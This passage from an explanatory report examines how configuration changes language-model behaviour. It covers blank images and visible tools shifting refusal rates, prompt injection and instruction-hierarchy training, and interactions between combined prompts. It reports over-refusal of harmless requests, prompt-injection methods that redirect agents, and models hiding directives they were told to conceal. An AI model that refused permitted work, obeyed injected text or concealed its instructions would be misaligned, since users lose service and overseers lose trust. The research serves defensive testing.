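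Sun and colleagues recommend that an agent complete five to ten ordinary tasks before it receives any risky request. An operator who followed this advice would make the conversation history part of the configuration, so a tester would have to account for which tasks the agent completed and in what order.

### What a blank image changes

In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) sent vision-language models the same requests with and without a plain white image, which adds nothing to what a request asks. The table below shows the percentage of requests refused, for requests that sound harmful but are not. In the last column, a system message also told the model to disregard the image.

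| Model | No image | Blank image | Blank image, told to disregard it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 64 | 52 |
| GPT-4o mini | 13 | 43 | 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11 | 34 | 28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15 | 14 | 47 |

The image raised refusals by 23 to 54 points for three models, and the instruction reversed only 6 to 12 of those points. On clearly neutral requests, such as everyday writing tasks, the image added at most 2 points for every model except Flash-Lite.

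The image had no effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the instruction did. In a further test without images, the researchers added the parts of the instruction one at a time. The model refused 14 per cent of requests with no system message, 24 per cent when a system message told it to respond to the text of the request, and 40 per cent when the message also mentioned an attached file. An operator who added such a sentence to cancel the effect of images would have increased refusals in a model that images did not affect.

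Zhang and colleagues accept that people may attach images more often to risky requests, which would make extra caution reasonable. But they argue that a sensible policy would not depend on which blank image the user attached, whereas Flash-Lite refused 22 percentage points more often with a black image than with a white one. The caution also helped on requests that really were harmful, where the blank image cut harmful responses from 18 to 0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 11 to 5 per cent for Flash-Lite.

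The effect varies too much for a tester to predict. Among the open models, Qwen3-VL 8B refused about 30 percentage points more of the harmless requests when the image was included, and adding the same number of tokens as text had no such effect. Three others showed no reliable change in that refusal rate, but one of them, Pixtral 12B, gave harmful responses to 81 per cent of harmful requests with the image and 48 per cent without it. The requests behind the table came from only two of the benchmark's ten categories, which the researchers acknowledge was a sampling error. They report that a rerun on all ten showed a larger effect.

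A tester who knows about these effects can add factors to the array, such as whether an image is attached and whether the number of earlier tasks is zero, five or twenty. This helps, but almost no tester would have thought to include the colour of a blank image, and even offering the model a tool it does not need can change what it refuses.

### Prompt injection

Nobody in these two studies was trying to change the configuration. In prompt injection, somebody is. Text from an untrusted source enters the sequence, and the model treats it as an instruction. A recruiter's assistant that reads CVs, for instance, may come across one with a sentence addressed to the assistant instead of the recruiter. (An operator who wants bad behaviour has no need of this, because the operator writes the system prompt.)

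In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C compares this with an older problem in databases. Websites used to build database commands by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, so visitors could type text that the database would execute. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's text so that the database never interprets the text as a command. Language models have no equivalent, because they process both instructions and data as tokens for predicting the next token.

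### Training a model to rank its instructions

Developers therefore train models to give some sources priority over others, an arrangement called the instruction hierarchy. In Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a paper from OpenAI, the model's provider ranks first, followed by the developer of the application (the operator), the user and finally the output of tools. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses and Cᵢ the set that source i would accept. Going down the ranking,

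Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they do not.

So a lower source can narrow the choice of answers but never overrule a higher source. Suppose an airline's rules forbid promising refunds, and a customer asks for French in one message and for a promised refund in the next. The request for French counts because an answer in French can follow the rules, but the refund request doesn't because any answer that granted it would break them.

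Even if a model followed this rule perfectly, configuration and input would not be as separate as a tester needs. The customer could still set the language, the tone and anything else the airline had left open. The rule also doesn't apply when no instructions conflict, as with twenty balance checks or a blank image. It would, however, keep the airline's explicit prohibitions in force whatever input came later.

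*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) notes that developers typically enforce the ranking through dedicated training. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini this way, using a second model to write messages that conflicted with a higher-ranking instruction and to revise them when they failed. GPT-5 Mini earned a reward whenever a small checking program confirmed that its answer had obeyed the higher instruction. The average share of correctly resolved conflicts rose from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent over 16 evaluations, and the score on an internal test of prompt injection rose from 44 to 100 per cent. Performance in ordinary chat declined modestly, with the model winning 66 per cent of comparisons against an older OpenAI model, down from 71 per cent.

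The researchers then paid 127 people to try to break the trained model, adapting their attempts as they went. The participants succeeded on 11.7 per cent of their tasks, compared with 36.2 per cent for the original model, and needed more attempts. When a second model checked the output, their success rate fell to 7.1 per cent. This is a large improvement, but the trained model had scored 100 per cent on a fixed test, so a perfect score on prepared cases does not rule out failures against people who keep trying.

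Results from other developers' models vary widely. In *IH-Benchmark* (2026), McCauley, Kan and Martin of HiddenLayer, which sells AI security products, ran 2,323 prepared conflicts five times each on 32 model configurations. On average, the models upheld the system prompt against the user in 84.6 per cent of cases and the user's task against text in tool results in 69.6 per cent. GPT-5.4 scored above 97 per cent on both. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.1 per cent on the first and 100 per cent on the second, while Grok 4.20 scored 92.7 and 61.2 per cent, so a tester cannot infer one kind of robustness from the other. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) distinguishes five ranks of instruction, which makes ten pairs to check.

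When text in a tool result asked for a different language or layout, the models in the benchmark kept to the original format only about half the time on average, so the tool result often acted as a setting. They were better at protecting confidential information, at 80 per cent. The ranking of instructions that is supposed to hold the configuration in place also depends on how the system prompt is worded. A detailed warning about tool results raised Grok 4.20's score on these conflicts from 31 to 89 per cent but left Qwen3 235B's at about 5 per cent.

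Small models may gain less from such training. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) trained Qwen3 8B on conflicts between system and user messages. The model's accuracy on conflicts involving tools rose from 33 to 39 per cent, although the training data contained no tool messages. Where the instructions agreed, accuracy was 84 per cent.

### Separating instructions from data inside the model

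*ASIDE* (2025) describes a change to the model itself. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, which is normally the same wherever the token comes from. In ASIDE, the embedding also depends on whether the token belongs to an instruction or to data. Adding imitation markers to outside text can then no longer make it pass for an instruction, because the label that separates instructions from data is not part of the text.

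This gives the model's later layers a much clearer signal, though they must still learn to act on it. Somebody must also assign the labels. The *ASIDE* paper does not cover general-purpose assistants, which would have to work out the roles during a conversation. That is hard because, for example, the old email about a refund arrives as data, but whether the assistant should act on it depends on what the customer says next.

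### Why official guidance does not rely on the boundary

In his NCSC post, David C describes training models to prioritise some instructions as one of several attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and other text on a technology that does not make one. He thinks that prompt injection may never be fully preventable. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre likewise tells organisations that a model cannot reliably distinguish instructions from other text. The best scores of 2026, which are newer than the NCSC post, show that some models now resist nearly all prepared conflicts, but they do not contradict the post's main point. A parameterised query prevents input from being treated as instructions whatever anyone types, whereas a benchmark measures how often a model fails on a sample of texts. The coverage argument needs a guarantee like the query's, because it draws conclusions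 about untested configurations from tested ones.

The NCSC post therefore advises developers to limit what the whole system can do, using safeguards that do not depend on a model. It passes on the rule that a model should have only the privileges of the party whose text it is processing. The airline could apply this by withdrawing the refund tool whenever the assistant reads incoming email. No message could bring the tool back, because the application, not the model, controls which calls are executed. The assistant might still write that a refund is on its way, but it could not pay one out.

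## Is a bad behaviour in a language model a fault with a location?

In the earlier example of a program that fails only when pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300, the defect is in a specific line of code. A programmer can find that line, correct it and run the failing test again.

Suppose instead that the airline's assistant sometimes promises refunds, although its system prompt forbids this. No line of code makes the promise. For each token, the model runs the whole text through the same large set of learned numbers, its weights, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Each sentence in the context can change the probability of the words that begin a promise, and of thousands of other words. The instruction "Reassure worried customers" might make refund promises more likely, apologies longer and refusals rarer. The bad behaviour is then an increased tendency to make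 promises, and there may be no statement in the code to correct.

### Testing without a location

To isolate a trigger, a tester usually removes settings from a failing test until the failure disappears. In deterministic software, each removal either stops the failure or leaves it unchanged. But suppose the airline's assistant promises a refund in 8 per cent of complaint conversations. When the tester removes instructions one at a time, the rate is 7 per cent without "Be polite", 6 per cent without "Keep answers short" and 3 per cent without "Reassure worried customers". If the airline tolerates 5 per cent, the instruction to reassure customers is the trigger. If it tolerates only 2 per cent, removing any one of these instructions isn't enough. The trigger combination therefore depends on the limit the airline chooses, and to find it the tester needs enough runs to estimate each failure rate.

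Faults are also harder to count in a language model. If correcting one line of code makes forty failing tests pass, programmers conclude that the forty failures had one cause. They have no equivalent rule for forty conversations that end in a refund promise. A new instruction might fix thirty of them and also change conversations that nobody was checking. The interaction rule depends on counting faults, because its percentages are shares of distinct failures, each with a known number of conditions.

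A similar question comes up with CVE identifiers, the public catalogue numbers for known security flaws. NVIDIA, which publishes models, argues that any identifier should be assigned to the application around a model, not to the model's weights. It compares this to SQL injection, an older database problem in which the flaw is in the application rather than the database. This would keep faults countable only by excluding those with no location in ordinary code.

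The inference from tested to untested configurations changes most for language models. In ordinary software, two configurations that run the same faulty line under the same conditions fail in the same way. In a dense language model, which uses all its weights for every token, a single harmless question runs practically all the code that any other question will run. A mixture-of-experts model selects some of its weights for each token, but even there nobody has written a separate branch for a topic such as refunds. Two prompts can run the same code and still produce different behaviour, because different numbers pass through it. Sharing code with a tested prompt is therefore almost no evidence about whether an untested prompt is safe.

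### Discriminability and response bias

When a new sentence changes many answers at once, an operator needs to know what kind of change it is. Signal detection theory, from the study of perception, separates two quantities that a refusal rate combines. Discriminability, or sensitivity, is how well a model's refusals separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Response bias is the model's general readiness to refuse.

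Let H be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and FA (for "false alarms") the share of harmless requests that it refuses. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) ≈ 1. Discriminability d′ and the criterion c, which measures bias, are then

d′ = z(H) − z(FA) and c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)].

A lower c means the model refuses more requests of both kinds. For example, a model that refuses 84 per cent of harmful requests and 16 per cent of harmless ones has d′ = 2 and c = 0. If the operator adds "Put safety first" and the figures become 93 and 31 per cent, c falls to −0.5 but d′ is still 2. An operator who tested only harmful requests would see a gain of nine percentage points, although the model separates the two kinds no better. If the figures had become 93 and 7 per cent, d′ would have risen to 3.

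If a model refuses every harmful request, z(H) is infinite. Analysts therefore often add 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of requests, as *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) does when measuring how well models predict their own refusals.

### System prompts mostly move the bias

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, measured both quantities in 13 models under 72 system prompts. The prompts belonged to eight families, each with its own priority, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification. Each family had three levels of clarity, with three wordings per level. Vague prompts only named the priority, explicit ones also stated when to apply it, and those at the third level added what to do in doubtful cases. Ten open models answered 600 unsafe and 250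 safe requests from two public benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered only 28 to 30 requests because of the cost.

All 13 models refused more readily under the refusal prompts than under the answering prompts, with average criteria of 0.302 and 0.553 (a lower criterion means a model refuses more readily). At a discriminability (d′) of 2.4, close to the study's average, that difference means refusing about 82 rather than 74 per cent of unsafe requests, and about 7 rather than 4 per cent of safe ones. Clearer prompts also lowered the criterion, from 0.506 for vague prompts to 0.435 for explicit ones and 0.363 for the third level, but discriminability barely changed, at 2.36, 2.35 and 2.41.

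The researchers compare the effects using partial η², the share of variation that a factor explains once the other factors' contributions are set aside. Partial η² for prompt family was 0.286 for bias and 0.080 for discriminability. For clarity it was 0.188 for bias and 0.014 for discriminability, and the effect on discriminability was not statistically significant. The choice of model mattered far more than the prompt, with values above 0.9 for both. Excluding the three models with few requests strengthened the contrast between bias and discriminability.

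These averages may hide larger changes in individual models. The analysis estimates a single effect of each prompt family across all 13 models, so if a prompt family raises discriminability in one model and lowers it in another, the changes tend to cancel. Gupta and Tanwisuth report that the direction of the differences in discriminability varied between models.

The result also depends on the definition of refusal, because a clarifying question counts as a non-refusal even when the request is unsafe. The clarification prompts raised the share of such replies from 32 to 47 per cent, which may be why their d′ was lower than that of the answering prompts (2.28 against 2.46). The labels came from a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and a human rater agreed with 72 of the 105 labels checked. Each prompt also had a single priority, whereas an operator's prompt usually combines many. The study provides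 solid evidence that these prompts move bias, but it doesn't rule out that some system prompt could improve discriminability.

An earlier paper, *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (Zheng, Yin and colleagues, 2024), found something similar inside models. Eight small open models were given 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions with matching verbs, such as how to construct a false narrative and how to construct a sturdy bridge. The models' activations, the numbers they compute while processing a text, separated the two groups even without a safety prompt. Safety prompts pushed both groups towards refusal without noticeably widening the separation. Llama 2 already refused the harmful questions, so Meta's standard safety prompt only raised its refusal rate on the harmless ones, from 4 to 21 per cent.

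A pure change of bias describes some of the other models less well. With the same prompt, Orca 2's compliance with harmful questions fell from 54 to 2 per cent, while its refusals of harmless ones rose only from 0 to 4 per cent. By the formulas above, its d′ rose from about 2.5 to 3.7. These estimates are rough because a rate of zero among 100 questions is compatible with a range of true rates, and because the researchers detected refusals of harmful and harmless questions by different methods.

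### When is a repair confirmed?

After correcting a line of code, a tester reruns the failed test and then the rest of the suite, in case the correction broke something else. If an operator has only moved a model's threshold, the failed request may now pass while harmless requests close to the threshold start to fail, and a suite made up of past failures will not include those harmless requests.

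Models with similar accuracy scores can also need opposite repairs. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that scored 65 and 64 per cent on a benchmark about when to call a tool. Gemma 2 9B rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it in most cases, including many where it should not have. An instruction to use tools more readily would help the first model but make the second worse.

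Dong and colleagues then tried two kinds of repair on four open models, using questions about whether a tool suits a situation. For instance, a humidifier helps in a very dry room but does harm in a dangerously wet one. All four models were too reluctant to answer yes. The first repair used steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to a model's activations, to make the model readier to act. The researchers then trained an unsteered copy to give the same answers. Accuracy on new questions rose by one to five points, with no significant change in sensitivity. On other benchmarks, accuracy rose by up to six points when a model had started out too cautious. When a model had started out too ready to act, accuracy generally fell or stayed about the same, with a worst drop of about ten points.

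The second repair trained the models on the correct answers. Accuracy rose by 17 to 24 points on questions whose tools and situations had not appeared in training, and sensitivity rose as well. There was no sign that the gain extended beyond questions of that form to other decisions about when to act. On the other benchmarks, sensitivity rose in some models and fell in others, and training on shuffled answers produced changes of similar size. From the first result alone, a software tester would probably have called the repair confirmed.

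### A tool that is merely visible

Operators also change a model's behaviour by giving it tools. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, gave eight open models harmful requests from AgentHarm, a safety benchmark for agents. In one condition, the model had no tools. In another, it could see the tools for the task and seven general ones, such as one for sending email, but was asked to answer in plain English. In a third, it was told to carry out the task with the tools. The table shows the percentage of requests refused.

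| Model | No tools | Tools visible, answer in prose | Told to use the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 97.1 | 78.7 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 96.8 | 81.1 | 29.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1 | 55.1 | 9.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.2 | 71.5 | 60.7 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 72.5 | 64.2 | 45.4 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5 | 87.1 | 78.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5 | 85.7 | 67.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8 | 88.9 | 79.4 |

Visible tools lowered the refusal rate in every model, by 6 to 39 percentage points, even though nobody had asked the model to use them. The system prompt in the last two columns also described the model as an autonomous assistant. In a separate condition, similar wording without tools had only small and inconsistent effects, so the tools probably account for most of the drop.

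One possible explanation is that models with tools fail to recognise harm. To test this, the researchers gave every request a harm score, using the difference between a model's average activations for harmful and for benign requests. Scores based on ordinary conversation still ranked a harmful request above a benign one in 76 to 91 per cent of pairs when the model was told to use tools, compared with 81 to 95 per cent in conversation itself, so most of the information about harm remained. However, at the same harm score, models refused less often when told to use tools, and the score at which they refused half the time was higher in all eight models.

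This looks like a change in response bias, but the parallel is imperfect. The researchers did not calculate d′, and a model may not use everything they can read from its activations. They also compared thresholds only between ordinary conversation and the condition in which the model was told to act. For tools that are merely visible, the evidence is the drop in refusals and a shift in the activations, and most of that shift occurred before anyone asked the model to act.

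Part of the gap may come from the scoring. A judge model read the replies in the tests without tools, while in the tests with tools the researchers counted a call to the relevant function as compliance. The very low figure for Llama 3.1 8B also depends on the format. On a larger set of requests, it refused 8 per cent in a single exchange and 32 per cent when it could work over several turns. The study includes no commercial models, and the researchers switched off extended reasoning where they could.

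A tester can easily add "tool visible" to a covering array, since it is a structural factor with two values. But the tool seems to change the model's threshold for refusing harmful requests in general. If a row with the tool visible produces a bad answer, the tool may have contributed without strictly being a trigger, because the model still refuses many other harmful requests when the tool is present.

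### How far does the contrast hold?

Ordinary software has diffuse problems too. A web page may load slowly because fifty components each waste a few milliseconds, and fixing any one of them makes little difference. Programmers set a limit on the loading time, measure it repeatedly and check that speeding up one part has not slowed down another. The airline would have to treat refund promises in much the same way. Language models are therefore less unusual than the comparison with a faulty line suggests. But this similarity doesn't make covering arrays any more suitable for testing them, because the arrays' guarantee never applied to slowness spread across many components.

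Timing faults narrow the contrast with language models less, because they are hard to reproduce but still have a location. If two processes book the same aircraft seat at once, the result may depend on which finishes first, and the failure may appear in one run out of a thousand. The fault is typically at a point where the code lacks a lock to make one process wait for the other. Adding the lock removes the failure, and a programmer can show why.

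Some failures of a language-model product have locations in the same sense. If the application offers the refund tool in the wrong conversations, or puts the wrong markers around the system prompt, a programmer can find and correct the line responsible.

Research on the inside of models more seriously challenges the view that bad behaviour is diffuse. As Rodríguez and colleagues recount, Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that refusal can depend strongly on a single direction in a model's activations, and that changing the activations along this direction substantially changes refusal. Later work challenged the idea that one direction is enough and found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. In steering experiments by Dong and colleagues, adding a single direction made 11 of 16 models significantly more likely to call a tool, but only four passed both of the study's checks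 that this particular direction was responsible.

Even where such a direction exists, adjusting it changes the model's readiness to refuse across many requests. Finding it therefore explains how the model produces refusals but doesn't identify what went wrong in one conversation. The parts of the model involved may also depend on the configuration. In seven dense models, Rodríguez and colleagues disabled sets of up to 8,000 neurons, the small computing units inside the model. The neurons that mattered most to the harm signal in conversation were partly different from those that mattered most when the model was told to use tools. A repair aimed at the neurons found in conversation might therefore do less once the operator adds a tool.

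Zheng and colleagues came closer to a selective repair. They replaced the written safety prompt with numerical inputs, which they trained to push harmful questions towards refusal and harmless ones away from it. When they started from Meta's safety prompt, the training cut compliance with harmful requests on one benchmark from 10.3 to 1.4 per cent, without reducing general performance on the test they used. A repair can thus improve how a model separates harmful from harmless questions without changing its weights. But the trained inputs are not sentences an operator could read or check, and the evidence that they work is a lower failure rate on a sample of requests.

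## Do the effects of combined instructions follow from the effects of each?

An operator who can test only a few prompts will be tempted to test instructions one at a time. If "Be polite" raises the rate of refund promises by one percentage point and "Reassure worried customers" raises it by three, the natural guess is that both together raise it by four. Researchers can check this guess with a factorial experiment. Several appeared in 2026, some on safety and others on ordinary work such as writing code.

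### Two warnings that catch less than one

In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, Litvak (2026) studied models that decide, without human review, whether to follow a link in an email. The test set, PhishNChips, contains 1,000 legitimate emails and 1,000 phishing emails, which try to trick the recipient into giving away a password or installing malware. The model receives a system prompt and a user prompt, which contains the email and a short task instruction. The developer writes the system prompt and the task instruction in advance, so both are part of the configuration.

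In one experiment, Litvak made each of the two prompts either neutral or security-focused. The table shows recall, the percentage of phishing emails that the model blocked.

| Model | Both prompts neutral | Only the user prompt security-minded | Only the system prompt security-minded | Both prompts security-minded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.8 | 67.4 | 98.5 | 85.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.1 | 71.1 | 97.8 | 93.1 |

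For Gemini 3 Flash, the security-minded user prompt alone adds 14.6 points and the security-minded system prompt alone adds 45.7. Addition therefore predicts 52.8 + 14.6 + 45.7 = 113.1 per cent for both together. The actual figure is 85.7, so the interaction effect is

85.7 − 98.5 − 67.4 + 52.8 = −27.4 points.

Recall can't exceed 100 per cent, so at least 13.1 of these points come from the ceiling and would appear however well the two prompts worked together. Log-odds have no ceiling. On that scale the four results, in the order of the table, are 0.11, 0.73, 4.18 and 1.79, and the interaction effect is

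1.79 − 4.18 − 0.73 + 0.11 ≈ −3.0.

If the effects had added in log-odds, the two prompts together would have caught 99.2 per cent of the phishing emails. The actual odds of catching one were about a twentieth of the predicted odds. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the interaction effect is −30.7 points, or −2.3 in log-odds.

The security-minded user prompt raises recall from 52.8 to 67.4 per cent when the system prompt is neutral, but lowers it from 98.5 to 85.7 per cent when the system prompt is security-minded. Changing the scale removed the 36-point interaction effect in the earlier example, but it can't remove this one, because any scale that keeps higher recall above lower recall can change the sizes of the rise and the fall but not their directions. Gemini 2.5 Flash shows the same reversal, with a rise of 26.0 points and a fall of 4.7.

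In Litvak's results, the user prompt raised Gemini 3 Flash's recall by 14.6 points in one situation and lowered it by 12.8 in the other. Litvak reports the average, a gain of only 0.9 points, and concludes that the system prompt matters much more, but the average conceals these opposite effects.

Litvak's table doesn't give the number of emails behind each figure. Even with only 100 per cell, a fall of 12.8 points would be more than three times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A bigger problem is that the table omits false positives, the legitimate emails that the model blocked. A model can reach 98.5 per cent recall by blocking almost everything. Suppose false positives fell from 57 to 14 per cent as recall fell to 85.7 per cent. Discriminability (d′) would then have risen slightly, from 2.0 to 2.1, and the second warning would have made the model less likely to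 block emails but no worse at telling which ones to block. This is plausible because Gupta and Tanwisuth found that system prompts mostly shift response bias. The table therefore shows that recall doesn't follow from the separate effects, but not whether the combined prompt is worse overall.

The study also has a single author and uses synthetic emails. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the phishing emails and was one of the two models tested on them.

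### From under 1 per cent to 97 per cent

In the main experiment, Litvak gave 11 models six prompts ranging from very cautious to very permissive. Depending on the prompt, the share of phishing emails that got through ranged from 7 to 55 per cent on average across the models, and from under 1 to 97 per cent for GPT-4o mini. The most permissive prompt described an executive assistant with a busy boss and discouraged "excessive verification". An operator could easily write a similar prompt without meaning to weaken security.

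Litvak attributes the whole range for GPT-4o mini to the system prompt, but the user prompts differed as well. In the cautious version, the user prompt also asked the model to evaluate whether the email might be phishing, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two prompts. Under the cautious prompt, GPT-4o mini also blocked more than 80 per cent of legitimate emails.

False positives also change how to interpret another result. When Litvak gave the models a narrower instruction, to check whether the sender's domain matches the domain in the link, Claude Haiku 4.5's recall fell to 75.4 per cent, from an average of 94.6 per cent under the six original prompts. The published figures imply that its false-positive rate also fell, from 81.2 to 2.6 per cent, which would raise d′ from about 0.7 to 2.6. The instruction therefore seems to have helped the model tell phishing from legitimate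 emails, although Litvak presents the result as a paradox in which a more specific instruction harms a capable model. Unlike most of the prompts that Gupta and Tanwisuth tested, this one gave the model a rule for telling them apart. The rule suits this test set unusually well, because 98.4 per cent of the legitimate emails in it have matching domains, and an attacker who knows the rule can satisfy it.

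The effect of an added instruction also depends on the model. Litvak expanded the domain rule to also permit blocking emails that looked suspicious for other reasons. GPT-4o mini's false positive rate rose from 3.8 to 8.2 per cent, while Claude Haiku 4.5's rose from 2.6 to 67.6 per cent. Haiku started lower and ended higher, so its increase is larger on any scale. Because the model version is also part of the configuration, this is an interaction between two settings. An operator who approved the permission on GPT-4o mini would still know little about how it affects false positives on Haiku.

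### Three constraints on a programming task

The effect of combined instructions can also differ from the sum of their separate effects when safety isn't involved. In *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026) asked five OpenAI models to solve 164 short programming problems under 27 prompts. The prompts combined three output formats (free text, JSON or XML), three personas (none, a generic developer or a senior expert) and three levels of urgency.

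The largest gap appeared in GPT-4o mini. The published percentages imply the following numbers of solved problems:

| Prompt | Problems solved out of 164 |
|---|---|
| No constraint | 121 |
| JSON only | 130 |
| Expert persona only | 117 |
| Moderate urgency only | 135 |
| All three, as predicted by addition | 140 |
| All three, as measured | 120 |

The shortfall of 20 problems equals the 12.2 percentage points that the paper reports. Calculating the prediction in log-odds gives almost the same result, 139 problems, so a ceiling doesn't explain the gap. JSON and urgency each helped when used alone, but the model did almost exactly as well with the combined prompt as with no constraint at all.

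Jadhav and colleagues call this shortfall a three-way interaction, but they calculate it as the whole difference from additivity:

gap = Y(all three) − Y(JSON) − Y(persona) − Y(urgency) + 2Y(none).

This gap includes any interactions between pairs. For example, if JSON and urgency improve the same answers, that overlap alone would produce a gap, and testing the pair would reveal it. A three-way interaction is what remains after accounting for the pairs. The formula also counts the unconstrained result twice, so if that result were two points too low, every gap for that model would look four points worse. All eight triple combinations fell short for GPT-4o mini, but they share this baseline, so they aren't eight independent confirmations. The paper's significance tests compare one prompt with another and don't test the interaction.

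The gap also varied between models. Averaged over the eight triple combinations, it was −7.6 points for GPT-4o mini and −4.2 for GPT-4o, but +1.7 for GPT-4.1 mini and +1.3 for GPT-4.1. Jadhav and colleagues suggest that the GPT-4.1 models were more robust because they were trained to follow instructions. They left the reasoning model o3-mini out of this comparison because it solved only 59.8 per cent of the problems without constraints but 88.6 per cent with JSON, leaving little room for further gains.

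These gaps are less of a concern for someone looking for the worst prompt. GPT-4o mini's lowest score, 70.1 per cent, came from the generic persona alone. GPT-4o's lowest, 75.0 per cent, came from JSON with the generic persona and no urgency. A set of tests covering every pair of values would include JSON with the generic persona, but might include it only with urgency added. Adding moderate urgency raised GPT-4o's score to 84.8 per cent, so a test of the pair with moderate urgency would have missed the problem.

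### A request with three parts

A safety experiment gives a clearer sign of a three-way interaction. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, examined when a model responds to a harmful request by calling a tool that fetches a web page. They divided each of 147 requests into a topic, such as a controlled substance, an operation, such as explaining how to produce it, and a detail, such as "step by step". They then tested all eight combinations of keeping or changing each part, where changing meant replacing the topic or operation with something neutral, or removing the detail. Because these are parts of a user's request, the experiment measures how pieces of text combine, not how an operator's instructions do.

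The table shows the percentage of requests for which the model called the tool. The last column is the average of seven open models.

| Harmful parts present | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 92.5 | 95.2 | 86.3 |
| Topic | 98.0 | 85.0 | 90.5 | 84.8 |
| Detail | 98.6 | 80.3 | 89.1 | 83.3 |
| Topic and detail | 97.9 | 81.0 | 80.3 | 81.6 |
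| Operation | 89.0 | 36.1 | 66.0 | 74.0 |
| Operation and detail | 89.7 | 34.7 | 61.2 | 70.6 |
| Topic and operation | 77.9 | 38.1 | 50.3 | 66.3 |
| All three | 46.9 | 25.9 | 22.4 | 48.8 |

Nawal and colleagues emphasise that the operation has the largest average effect, but the bottom row is more informative about combinations. For GPT-4.1, adding the detail lowers the rate by 31 points when the topic and operation are both present, and changes it by less than two points otherwise.

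To calculate the three-way interaction, one compares the interaction between topic and operation with and without the detail. For GPT-4.1 it is

- without the detail: 77.9 − 98.0 − 89.0 + 100.0 = −9.1 points;
- with the detail: 46.9 − 97.9 − 89.7 + 98.6 = −42.1 points.

The three-way interaction is the difference, −33.0 points. It is −19.0 points for both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, and −13.9 points on average for the open models.

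The interaction again depends on the scale used. In Claude Haiku 4.5 without the detail, the interaction between topic and operation is −11.0 points but only 0.1 in log-odds, so their effects nearly add up on the log-odds scale. With the detail, the interaction is −1.0 in log-odds. The three-way term is therefore about −1.1, but with 147 requests its standard error is roughly 0.7, so the evidence from this model alone is weak. The evidence from GPT-4.1 is stronger. When the operation is present, the interaction between topic and detail is about −1.5 in log-odds, around three times its standard error.

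Pairwise testing could miss this effect. Four tests cover every pair of on/off values for three factors: none of the parts, topic with operation, topic with detail, and operation with detail. GPT-4.1 called the tool in at least 77.9 per cent of cases in all four, so a tester would not see that the rate fell to 46.9 per cent when all three parts were present. Here the tester would overestimate how often the model calls the tool for a complete harmful request, but the same tests could also miss a combination that led to more calls.

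Part of the effect may come from how the researchers built the requests. The complete requests are verbatim from HarmBench, a public safety benchmark, while GPT-4o wrote the other seven versions. Models may have been trained on the original wording and learned to refuse it. Some interaction is also expected, because a detail such as "step by step" is harmless unless it is attached to a harmful task. When another model checked the division into parts, it accepted all three parts for only 86 of the 134 requests it could judge. On those 86, the average effects of the parts stayed nearly the same, but the paper doesn't report whether the three-way interaction did.

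In Mistral 7B, one of the open models, the effect of the harmful operation reversed depending on the other parts. It raised the rate of tool calls from 7.5 to 21.1 per cent when the other parts were neutral, but lowered it from 4.8 per cent to zero when both were harmful, though that fall amounts to only seven requests. A low rate of tool calls doesn't necessarily mean the model is safe. In the study's main test, Mistral 7B rarely called the tool, but when it didn't, it gave a harmful answer from its own knowledge 64.5 per cent of the time.

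The same paper tests two defences that an operator could use, a safety warning in the system prompt and a restrictive description of the tool. Together they lowered harmful tool calls by 35.8 points in one open model and raised them by 2.4 points in another. The published figures cover only the two defences combined, so they don't show whether either one added anything to the other.

### Other ways in which effects combine

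*SameFact* (2026), also on safety, measures how strongly the same safety facts change a model's first action under different presentations. It varies two features of the presentation, called choice and frame, in a 2×2 design. The interaction effect was 12.1 points for Qwen, 13.4 for GLM, 18.9 for Gemma and 28.0 for Mistral, and all four confidence intervals exclude zero. For DeepSeek, the figures imply an interaction of about 24 points in the opposite direction. In Mistral, changing the choice feature raised sensitivity to the facts by 9.7 points under one frame and lowered it by 18.3 under the other. A safety check that measures a feature's effect under one presentation may therefore get the direction of that effect wrong for another, even if the facts are the same.

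Some effects that seem to come from an instruction come from a different factor that usually accompanies it. In *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models*, Shi, Tifft and Xing (2026) gave models hidden directives and told them not to mention their instructions. They measured how easily a second model could detect the directive from the first model's written reasoning. Harmful directives were easier to detect than harmless ones in all eight models. But a harmful directive usually also conflicts with the expert role that the system prompt assigns, so they added harmful directives that fitted the role and harmless ones that didn't.

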